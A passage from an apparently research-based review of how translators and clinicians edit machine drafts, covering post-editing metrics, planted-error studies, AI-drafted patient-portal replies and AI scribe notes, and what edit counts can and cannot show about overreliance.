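| Does both, and replaces "clinic" with "surgery" and "call" with "phone" | 5 | 0.42 | Right |

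Only one translator's version would send patients to the clinic an hour late, and that translator has neither the highest nor the lowest score. To interpret any of these numbers, a researcher needs to know what the translators were supposed to do, how much they changed for reasons of taste, and what they missed.

Clients ask for light or full post-editing. Light post-editing makes as few changes as possible to produce a text that readers can understand and use, while full post-editing aims for publishable quality. The first translator in the table met the standard for light post-editing but not for full. Neither level is better in general, and how much correction a draft deserves depends partly on who will read it. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) cites a survey in which Bowker offered members of Canada's language minorities four versions of short government texts, along with the time and cost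 of producing each. Among English speakers, 49% chose the light version and 38% the full one. Among French speakers, 71% preferred a translation made without a machine, though half of those respondents were language professionals.

Translators also make preferential edits, which replace one acceptable wording with another. To measure how much translators edit good work, Zouhar and colleagues mixed an existing human translation with the output of 13 machine systems. The translators could not tell which was which. On a scale of textual similarity where 1 means identical, the human translation scored 0.90 against its corrected version, and the machine drafts averaged 0.75. The 0.90 serves as an expert baseline, a measure of how much one expert would change another's draft. Without it, a reader might attribute all the editing of a machine draft to flaws in the draft.

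The baseline reflects both taste and real errors, because human translations contain mistakes too. In a second stage, Zouhar and colleagues told 17 reviewers to correct only true errors. The reviewers still changed the unedited human translation more than the unedited output of one machine system (similarity 0.87 against 0.92), but they rated the errors in the machine output as more serious (0.83 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 3).

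The clearest evidence on missed errors comes from Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*. Four people from the translation field, including students and professors, and 16 language-technology specialists corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts about language technology. Both groups had instructions to make the text fit for a French-language journal. The translators averaged an HTER of 8.0, or 8 edits per 100 words, and the specialists scored over 10 points higher. The specialists scored higher for all three translation systems: 13.8 against 7.1 for DeepL, 19.7 against 8.5 for Systran, and 24.4 against 10.6 for eTranslation.

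Taken alone, the translators' score suggests that the drafts were nearly ready to publish. Minder and colleagues offer two other explanations. Translators learn to make only necessary changes, or they may have lacked the specialist knowledge to see the errors. To find out more, they labelled passages in the 24 abstracts that both groups had corrected:

| Machine's wording | What the editor did | Translators | Specialists |
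|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Corrected it | 194 | 255 |
| Faulty | Changed it but left it faulty | 33 | 30 |
| Faulty | Left it alone | 131 | 68 |
| Sound | Changed it to another sound wording | 49 | 99 |
| Sound | Made it worse | 26 | 33 |

Both explanations have some support. The translators made half as many changes from one sound wording to another as the specialists did, which fits their training, but they also left nearly twice as many faults untouched. If overreliance is the share of faulty parts that remain faulty, it was 46% for the translators (164 of 358) and 28% for the specialists (98 of 353). Underreliance can't be calculated in the same way from the table, because nobody counted the sound passages that the editors left alone. On a quality scale up to 100, the raw translations averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the specialists' versions 87.2.

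The comparison is weak evidence about translators in general, because it included only four of them and the specialists were encouraged to edit their own papers, so many already knew what the text should say. Labelling each change, and each fault that nobody changed, is still a better measure than HTER because it separates repairs, changes made for taste, and missed errors. HTER adds the first two together and omits the third. Labelling takes hours of expert work, so Minder and colleagues could do it for only a small part of their 337 corrected abstracts.

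### Staying close to the machine's wording

Errors in machine translation can survive even when a translator edits the sentence that contains them. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) calls this the "telephone game" effect, after the children's game in which a message changes as it passes from player to player. In one case, the machine translation gave the word "today" the wrong role in the sentence, and the edited version kept the error. In another, the machine translation changed the name of a piece of software, and nobody changed it back. The paper also found over-editing, in which people rewrote translations that were already accurate and fluent. People who only marked errors were less prone to this because marking gave them less freedom.

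The machine draft can influence a post-edited translation even when the final text contains no errors. Toral compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three collections covering five language directions, from German-English to Chinese-English. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Post-edited texts had 1% to 5% less variety than translations from scratch in every comparison, and raw machine output had less still. In most comparisons, post-edited sentences were also closer in length to the source sentences. Toral concludes that the draft primes the translator, who adds some variety but not as much as someone translating from scratch. This is a form of anchoring, which also affects people who write original texts with AI.

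The evidence has weak points. In one collection, professionals did the post-editing, but the from-scratch translations were by volunteers, who may not all have been professionals. In another, the people who translated from scratch worked from Czech originals, while the post-editors worked from translations of those originals. The Chinese-English collection has neither problem, and its 4.8% loss of variety was among the largest.

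Whether the loss matters depends on the text. A novel may suffer from a narrower vocabulary, but a software manual may gain from using the same word for the same thing throughout. HTER can't help decide whether the loss matters, because it is equally low when a translator judged the machine's wording to be best and when the translator never thought of another.

### Highlighting likely errors

Software might help translators catch errors by highlighting where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 42 professionals. Twenty-four of them corrected English-Italian or English-Dutch machine translations of social media posts and medical abstracts. A quarter of these translators worked without highlights. The others saw highlights from one of three sources: a model trained on human error labels, the translation system's own uncertainty, or earlier edits (passages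 that at least two of three previous translators had changed). The remaining 18 professionals made those earlier edits or judged the results.

The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in each language, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. Two details make it less certain that the highlights caused all of this gain. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators who saw them did no better than those whose highlights covered about two thirds. One wrong acronym was not highlighted in the version based on earlier edits, but 58% of the translators using that version corrected it, compared with none of those without highlights. With six people per condition, differences between individuals may explain part of the gain.

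Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much as those who did not, while Dutch translators who saw them edited about a third less. More editing did not reliably mean better translations, as the Italian results show. The last column gives the number of major errors in a sample of the corrected text, averaged over three translators. The uncorrected machine translation had 55.

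| Highlights (Italian) | Share of text edited | Major errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 |
| From earlier translators' edits | 12% | 6 |
| From the system's uncertainty | 13% | 42 |
| From a model trained on error labels | 16% | 28 |

The group that edited most left more major errors than the group that edited least. Poor highlights may have drawn attention to harmless passages, or the three translators without highlights may have been more accurate. In either case, an edit score would not show the difference in major errors.

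Highlights did not consistently speed up the work, and several translators found them distracting because they often marked correct text. Most translators also said the highlights had not influenced their editing, but the Italian figures contradict this. Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving the highlights' accuracy may not be enough to make them useful to professionals.

### What carries over to other drafts

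Methods for studying post-editing transfer easily to other kinds of text. Researchers can calculate an edit score for any draft, and they now do so for AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) studied editing time in grammar correction. Professional editors took 31 seconds per sentence when they started from the original text and about 27 seconds when software had corrected it first. Rewording and punctuation changes had the largest effects on editing time, but deciding whether a sentence needed correction also had an effect. A count of edits doesn't capture that decision when the editor leaves the sentence unchanged.

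The same ambiguities arise when people edit AI drafts of letters or reports. Anyone who reports the amount of editing should also state what the editors were asked to do and how much they would have changed a colleague's draft, and should check a sample of the unchanged passages.

Unlike translators, people who correct other kinds of AI output do not have a source text to check it against. A translator who wonders about "half past eight" can look at the German, while someone who reads only the English has no reason to doubt a plausible opening time. Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who corrected translations without seeing the original produced worse results. A doctor correcting a drafted reply can consult the patient's record, but the record does not determine what the reply should say. An essay writer may have nothing comparable to consult.

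A source text helps post-editors only if they compare it closely with the translation. One of the planted errors in QE4PE removed the "no" from a medical abstract's statement that a study had found no significant differences. The translators could see the English sentence beside the translation, and the error was highlighted for most of those who saw highlights. Still, 14 of the 24 professionals left it uncorrected.

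## Clinicians' editing of AI-drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their clinicians through a portal, a secure messaging page linked to the medical record. Since 2023 some hospitals have used LLMs to draft the replies, mostly with software from Epic, an American supplier of record systems. The LLM drafts a reply from the patient's message and parts of the record. The clinician sees the message and the draft and can start from the draft or a blank reply. Nothing goes to the patient until the clinician sends it.

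### What counts as using a draft

Staff at NYU Langone Health in New York clicked "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the software showed them a draft, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which covers more than 55,000 patient messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. On these figures, the Dutch physicians relied on AI drafts about three times as often as the New York staff.

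Most of that difference may come from the definition. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some physicians had opened the draft by accident and then deleted it, so they compared each draft with the reply using BLEU-1, a measure of shared words. Of the 529 replies that began from a draft, 227 (43%) kept more than about a tenth of it. That is 25% of all 919 replies, which is much closer to the New York figure. The New York figure would also fall under the same test.

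The cutoff of a tenth is rough. ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words, had a median of 0.58 for the replies below the cutoff and 0.16 for replies that began blank, so many physicians who seemed to discard the draft probably kept some of it. Word overlap is also a poor measure of how much the advice changed. One Dutch draft told a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The physician wrote a longer and warmer reply that advised four weeks. Changing "three" to "four" in the draft would have changed the instruction just as much, with almost no effect on the overlap.

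The rate also depends on how researchers average. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 162 clinicians at Stanford had a mean rate of 20%. This averages the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 200. Pooling all the replies gives about 14%.

| Hospital | What the researchers counted | Rate |
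|---|---|---|
| NYU | Clicks on "Start with Draft" where the software showed a draft | 19.4% |
| Stanford | The same click, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
| Stanford | The same click, as a share of all replies with a draft available | 14% |
| Dutch hospital | Replies that began from the draft | 58% |
| Dutch hospital | Replies that began from the draft and kept more than about a tenth of it | 25% |

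Rates also depend on who is in the study. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial in which use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, but the follow-up had added 17 nurses to the original 27 physicians. In the same trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Rates depend on which messages are counted, too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NYU system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If the 19.4% covers only answered messages, staff used about 4% of all drafts.

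None of these rates shows whether clinicians relied on the drafts appropriately. A low rate is right if the drafts are poor, as some were. The Dutch hospital had instructed its model not to give medical advice, so its drafts contained little that physicians could use when patients asked for advice. In Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, six clinicians who did not know the source of each draft rated Epic's drafts 2.95 out of 5, and drafts from two newer systems 4.27 and 4.39. Using a fifth of the drafts might be sensible with Epic's system but wasteful with the other two. A high rate is ambiguous too, because clinicians may have sent the drafts without checking them. Rates based on clicks can also miss reliance, because clinicians can read a draft before choosing, and one who starts from a blank reply may still repeat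 the draft's advice.

The time measurements are inconclusive too. NYU staff took a median of 331 seconds when they started from a draft and 355 when they wrote from scratch, but they chose which drafts to use and may have used them for easier messages. The Dutch physicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank reply (74 seconds against 88) but more time reading first (53 against 34), so the total times were nearly the same. At Stanford, reply times did not change noticeably, but the 73 clinicians who completed both surveys rated their mental workload at 47 out of 100 after the pilot, down from 61. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of that drop may have had other causes.

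### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether clinicians catch mistakes by planting errors in some of the drafts, as in the QE4PE translation study, and checking whether those errors remain in the replies participants send. The planted part then has a ground truth, even though the rest of the reply could be written in many acceptable ways.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician addressed all four. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, so overreliance, measured as the share of faulty components kept, was about 67%.

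At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft, but only seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each draft and still left the error in. Measured by edit distance, these physicians would have been counted as having corrected the draft.

In a survey, 90% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate, so at least four physicians called the drafts trustworthy without calling them accurate. The high trust rating isn't unreasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, but trusting the drafts did not help the physicians find the errors in the other four.

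With only 20 physicians, the figures are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar physicians who would miss it is about 43% to 82%. Even the lower end would be worrying in a clinic. The small number of errors is a more serious limitation, because four mistakes cannot represent all the ways a draft can fail. A wrong dose may be much easier or harder to spot than a missing warning, so a different set of four errors could have produced a much higher or lower score.

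The error rate may also have affected how carefully the physicians read. Four faulty drafts in 18 is 22%, and whether that is realistic depends on what counts as an error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 drafts from live use at Stanford and found errors in 57. That sample overstates the problem, because an AI checker had flagged half of the drafts in it but flagged only about a fifth of drafts overall. But even if all 50 flagged drafts were faulty, seven of the other 50 must have been too, which implies errors in roughly 30% of all drafts. Many of these errors, such as recommendations that did not fit the clinic's procedures, were minor compared with a planted error.

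Dangerous errors are probably rarer. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), oncologists saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings of GPT-4 drafts (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. If physicians see a serious error in one draft in 13 rather than one in four or five, they may read less carefully and miss a larger share of these errors.

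A simulation also omits features of clinical work that could make physicians miss more or fewer errors. A physician who knows the patient may notice a wrong detail that a stranger would accept, and may take more care when a real person could be harmed, but a physician answering messages late in the evening may take less. In practice, clinicians also ignore most drafts. If they used 19.4% of drafts, as at NYU, and missed two thirds of the errors in them, 100 faulty drafts would lead to about 13 faulty replies. The number could be lower if clinicians tend to skip the worst drafts.

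Planted errors measure only overreliance. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study could have deleted useful warnings from the 14 sound drafts without affecting the score. A fuller experiment would plant more errors of more kinds, vary how often they occur, and have other clinicians judge the changes to sound passages. It would also log whether the physician opened the patient's record. A live inbox would make the test more realistic, but someone would have to intercept every uncorrected error before it reached a patient.

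### Comparing a draft with the clinician's own reply

A hospital may want to know how much of an ordinary draft, with no planted error, its clinicians would change. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* without asking anyone to edit. They take a reply that a clinician wrote without the draft and calculate how much of the draft would have to change to say the same things, which they call the edit-F1 score.

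Suppose a patient feels dizzy after starting a new blood pressure tablet, and the clinician's own reply has four sentences. Seegmiller and colleagues trained a separate model to search the AI draft, for each of these sentences, for content that the clinician would not need to rewrite.

| Clinician's own reply | Matching content in the AI draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry you've been feeling dizzy. | Sorry to hear about your dizziness. | Expected match |
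| Does it happen when you stand up? | None | Expected addition |
| Have you fainted at all? | None | Expected addition |
| Please call us to book a check-up. | Call the office to make an appointment. | Expected match |

The model then removes the matched content from the draft and counts the sentences that remain. Here there are four: dizziness is a common side effect, it usually fades, drink plenty of water, and keep taking the tablets. These are expected deletions. Three formulas combine the counts:

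precision = matches / (matches + deletions) = 2/6 = 0.33

recall = matches / (matches + additions) = 2/4 = 0.50

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already supplies. The edit-F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A very long draft might cover everything the clinician wanted to say and still score badly, because the clinician would have to delete most of it.

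A second version of the score compares themes. Seegmiller and colleagues worked with clinicians to define eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, medical assessment, treatment plans and logistics. In the example, the clinician's reply covers empathy, symptom questions and logistics, and the draft covers empathy, assessment, treatment and logistics. Empathy and logistics match. Precision is therefore 2/4, recall is 2/3 and the theme score is 0.57. A draft that asks a different question about the same symptom would get credit for theme but not for content.

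The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that listed the themes, scored 0.26 for content and 0.64 for themes on 100 partly synthetic messages. Smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers had average content scores of no more than 0.15 when Seegmiller and colleagues compared the models' drafts with replies clinicians had sent. Those replies may depend on facts the models were not given, and clinicians often write them in a hurry.

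Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a content score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. This assumes that clinicians would edit every draft until it matched the reply they would have written unaided, and that deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one. The score also depends on the matching model, which agreed with human judgements on 96% of test cases, but there were only 50 cases, all using drafts from a single LLM.

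### How well one clinician's reply predicts another's

Seegmiller and colleagues needed an expert baseline to interpret the score of 0.26, which looks poor because it suggests that about three quarters of the work remains. Zouhar and colleagues had a similar baseline in the human translation they mixed in with machine drafts. Seegmiller's team asked one physician and two nurses to answer the same 40 synthetic messages, then treated each clinician's reply as a draft for each of the others, which gave six pairings and 240 comparisons.

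| Source of the draft | Content precision | Content recall | Content edit-F1 | Theme edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the themes in its prompt | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

A colleague's reply would have needed about as much editing as Gemini's, so much of the expected editing comes from differences between clinicians. The precision and recall figures show that Gemini's drafts contained more of what a clinician wanted to say than a colleague's replies did, but also more text to delete.

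Two clinicians can reply very differently to the same message. A patient wrote that over-the-counter medicines were not relieving seasonal allergies, and asked for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped. The other asked six questions, including whether the patient had a fever or had started new medicines, then told the patient to book an appointment and to call if the symptoms got worse. The replies share only the question about what had helped. If the short reply were a draft for the long one, there would be one match, one deletion and seven additions, for a score of 0.20, even though neither reply is wrong. The clinicians in the study also disagreed about whether to tell patients what to do if they get worse, and some felt that these instructions burden patients more than they help.

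A low edit-F1 score therefore does not show that a draft is bad. A score close to the expert baseline doesn't show that it is good either, because drafts with similar scores may need different kinds of edits. Without special guidance, the smaller models in Seegmiller and colleagues' study recommended treatment in 82% of their drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. A clinician might edit a colleague's reply because it asks different questions. A model's draft with the same score could do more harm if it needs editing because it offers treatment before anyone has asked a question.

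The baseline also comes from only three clinicians at one hospital system. They filled in a form with a separate box for each theme, which probably made their replies longer than usual. Researchers could build a better baseline by recruiting more clinicians and asking them which of their colleagues' sentences they would change. Many would probably leave a colleague's extra question in.

### Whether edited replies follow the draft

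Clinicians also leave much of an AI's text unchanged. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third gave the AI instructions for changing its draft. The surgeons who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. They spent an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds for answers written from scratch. The drafts they changed took 50 seconds each and the rest took about 21, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged.

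One surgeon described a draft with advice that patients wait one week after surgery before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left the advice because it was "not completely wrong." This was overreliance by the surgeon's own standard, though it might have been a reasonable concession by a colleague's, since surgeons differ on such advice.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues found in 2023 that edited replies can follow the draft closely. Six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered messages from simulated cancer patients on their own, and later edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Other physicians classified the content of all three. The edited replies differed clearly in content from the oncologists' own, but not detectably from the drafts.

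Editing also made the oncologists agree more on what a reply should contain. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who edit the same text will agree more even if the text is wrong, so the increase does not show that the oncologists had found the right answer. Chen, Guevara and colleagues suspect anchoring, and suggest that the oncologists may have adopted the model's assessment when they were supposed to use the model to express their own.

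The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies but, most importantly, were less likely to tell the patient to come in, whether urgently or not. Most of the drafts that the oncologists considered harmful were wrong about how urgent the problem was. An oncologist who keeps a draft's structure and improves its wording could therefore send a fuller reply that omits a necessary instruction to come in.

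A reply that resembles the draft may still be better than one the clinician would have written alone. Surgeons in Sharma and colleagues' study rated one another's answers without knowing how each had been written, and they scored the edited drafts higher than the answers written from scratch for accuracy, completeness and safety. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and the edited drafts 335, so the raters may have rewarded detail, and may also have guessed the source from the length. Still, the result suggests that leaving a sentence unedited is not always a failure of judgement.

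Researchers could borrow from the judge-advisor experiment to separate helpful from harmful influence. For a random sample of messages, the clinician would record one key decision before seeing the draft, such as how soon the patient needs to be seen. If the decision in the final reply is different, other clinicians could judge which decision is safer without knowing which came first. Recording one decision takes a few seconds, so a hospital could do this in ordinary practice without asking anyone to write each reply twice.

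## Clinicians' editing of AI-written visit notes

After seeing a patient, a clinician writes a note for the medical record about what the patient reported, what the examination found and what happens next. Many clinicians now let an "ambient" AI system, or AI scribe, write the first draft. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone records the conversation, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript that marks who is speaking. An LLM then drafts the note by selecting and arranging material from the transcript, sometimes with information from the patient's record. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which then enters the record.

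Both speech recognition and the LLM can introduce errors. In one test that O'Kane and colleagues cite, speech recognition changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. The LLM can add, drop or misplace information even when the transcript is accurate. But because a visit note describes an event, researchers can check parts of it against a recording of the visit, if one still exists, which they cannot do with a reply to a patient.

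### Why a low share of edits is ambiguous

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 individual notes, 935 of them from family practice and internal medicine.

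The vendor's measure is a form of edit distance:

share changed = words added, substituted or deleted / words in the final note

The share therefore includes words the AI never wrote. A physician who keeps all 150 words of a draft and adds 50 is counted as having changed 50/200, or 25%.

A low share may mean that the drafts were good. Physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own visits and gave 68% the top score. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note. A hurried reader who missed such errors would also have a low share. Taylor and colleagues report the ratings and the edits separately, so readers can't tell from their results whether the 143 untouched notes needed no changes.

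Physicians may also differ in what they want a note to contain. The pilot's figures for each specialty support this explanation:

| Specialty | Notes with edit data | Median share changed | Range of quality scores (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 571 | 8.3% | 1.8 to 4.0 |
| Internal medicine | 364 | 9.5% | 1.4 to 4.0 |
| Pediatrics | 4 | 22.4% | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| Otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) | 21 | 34.4% | 4.0 only |

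The otolaryngologists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they edited more than any other group in the table. They probably wanted a different kind of note from the one the scribe wrote. But the pilot included only three otolaryngologists, so the amount of editing could reflect one or two people's habits.

### Repairs and changes of style

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI drafts and final versions of 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. The researchers divided the changes into 713 passages and labelled each by subject. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Terminology changed in 11.6%, and tone or certainty in 7.2%.

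An edit about a fact does not always correct an error, so these figures do not establish that clinicians mostly repair errors. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail to a statement that may have been true. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct.

The same team then asked 30 clinicians for their reasons, in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned protecting the record's accuracy. More of them mentioned adding detail that their specialty expects (25), meeting billing, legal and evidentiary standards (25), and making the note more professional and quicker to read (26). Together, the two studies suggest five kinds of edit:

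| Kind of edit | Example | How to tell whether the draft was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | The draft attributes a spouse's transplant to the patient | Check the recording |
| Adding a missing detail | The clinician adds a symptom that the patient denied having | Check the recording, then judge whether the note needs the detail |
| Changing the certainty | "Due to" becomes "likely due to" | Check the recording and the medical evidence |
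| Meeting billing or legal requirements | The clinician adds how many weeks of physical therapy the patient tried before surgery | Check the insurer's or hospital's rules |
| Changing the style | "She's doing okay" becomes "patient reports stable condition" | Check that the meaning is the same |

Only the first kind of edit is always a repair. The next two may be repairs or preferences, and one edit can serve several purposes. A clinician who had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" described the wording as legal protection, but it may also be more accurate. Even a change of terminology can change the facts in a note. Guo and colleagues give the example of a clinician who replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc", which is a different finding.

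Several of the interviewed clinicians complained that drafts turned a possibility into a definite diagnosis. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for signs of this in 62,811 pairs of draft and final sections. In the text that clinicians reworded, 4,803 sections went from no hedging to some, and 3,135 went from some to none. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". But the reworded text also grew by more than 40%, and its rate of hedging rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 hedges per 100 words, based on the study's averages. The study also counted everyday words such as "or" and "if" as hedges. The counts are therefore weak evidence that clinicians make notes more cautious overall, although the interviews show that some soften particular claims on purpose.

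Counting changed words cannot distinguish these kinds of edit. Suppose a patient says that climbing stairs brings on chest pain, but the draft reads "The patient reports no chest pain on exertion." One clinician deletes "no", which changes 0.5% of the words if the final note has 200. Another clinician misses the error but rewrites a 60-word paragraph about the patient's diet without changing its meaning, which changes 30%. The first edit could lead to urgent heart tests, while the second makes no difference to the patient's care. Deleting a correct "no" by mistake would also change 0.5% of the words.

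*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness, but the note stated that the patient denied both.

### What the draft leaves out

If the draft omits a blood thinner that the patient mentioned and the clinician doesn't notice, the signed note matches the draft and the edit count is zero, just as it would be for a perfect sentence. A reader can question a wrong drug name because it is on the page, but to notice a missing drug, the clinician has to remember the conversation or have a list of what the note should contain.

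Simulations suggest that omissions are common. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, researchers turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud to one of two commercial scribes, then searched the 44 resulting drafts for errors. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, and they cite two other simulations in which the share was 76% and 86%. The share was only 23% in their own audit, but they had told their AI reviewers to reject any suspected error that they could defensibly reject. This may have lowered the share, because it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that a wrong dose was right.

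The Davis physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated, more than any other type of error. They counted any missing item that they would have included in their own note, so another physician might have counted fewer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested how much such omissions matter by comparing AI drafts with notes that physicians wrote by hand. Six omissions were found in 50 drafts. Six physicians had each written a note for every one of those six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the draft. Most of the missing items were probably unimportant, although physicians can share a habit of leaving out something that matters.

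It is unclear whether clinicians miss omissions more often than other errors. O'Kane and colleagues suggest they may, because noticing that something is missing is harder than correcting a visible mistake. But when Biro and colleagues planted errors in replies to patients, physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. The experiment used only four planted errors, so it cannot settle the question.

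AI reviewers are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM would score a flawed note below an intact copy. Across eight designs, it did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when text had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance. The LLM did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one.

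Human researchers could use the same procedure to measure the share of a draft's omissions that remain when the clinician signs. They would list the important facts from the recording before reading the draft. They would also need a rule for facts that appear in the wrong place. When Fox and colleagues examined 40 suspected omissions that their AI reviewers had rejected, ten were facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. An allergy mentioned only in the patient's history, for example, is in the note, but a doctor who checks the allergy list will not see it.

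### Pairing edits with a blinded verdict

Another way to interpret an amount of editing is to have independent experts rate the result. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. A hospital-course summary tells the patient's next doctor what happened during a stay. The LLM wrote it from the notes in the record, without a recording.

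The researchers chose 100 stays at NYU Langone Health and took two summaries of each, one by the LLM and one by the physicians who had treated the patient. Ten resident physicians edited the summaries without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to make each summary complete, concise, easy to follow and free of invented content. Because the LLM's summaries were longer, Small and colleagues adjusted the edit count for length:

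share edited = characters added, substituted or deleted / characters in the longer version

On average, residents edited 31.5% of the text in the LLM's summaries and 44.8% in the physicians', which serves as an expert baseline. Neither figure is comparable with the 9.0% at Davis, because physicians there only had to produce a note they were willing to sign and because the formulas differ. If an editor cuts a 200-word text to 100 words, the Davis formula gives 100%, while the formula used for the residents' edits gives about 50%.

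Small and colleagues also estimated how much editing changed each summary's meaning. They used a language model to represent each text as a list of numbers, then compared the lists from before and after editing. By this measure, editing shifted the meaning of the LLM's summaries by 2.4% and that of the physicians' by 4.9%. These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody has established how large a shift matters to a patient, and deleting a single "no" might barely change them.

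Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited summaries in pairs, again without being told which was which. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the summaries drafted by the LLM as clearly more complete. On invented or mistaken content, they preferred the summary drafted by a physician in 52 comparisons and the one drafted by the LLM in 19, and saw no difference in 129. The combined quality scores did not differ detectably.

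The ratings show that, after editing, the LLM's summaries were more complete but had slightly more errors, most of them minor. An edit score alone would have suggested that they were simply better. The ratings don't show how many errors the residents missed, because nobody rated the summaries before editing, and the residents may have introduced some errors themselves. Three minutes may also have been too short for careful checking. A stronger study would have the senior physicians rate each summary before and after editing, and would record which errors the residents removed, kept or introduced.

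### What a recording can settle

A recording of a visit can show that a note is wrong. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, but one scribe's note read "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a type of splint). In a telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible by phone. One scribe still wrote a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

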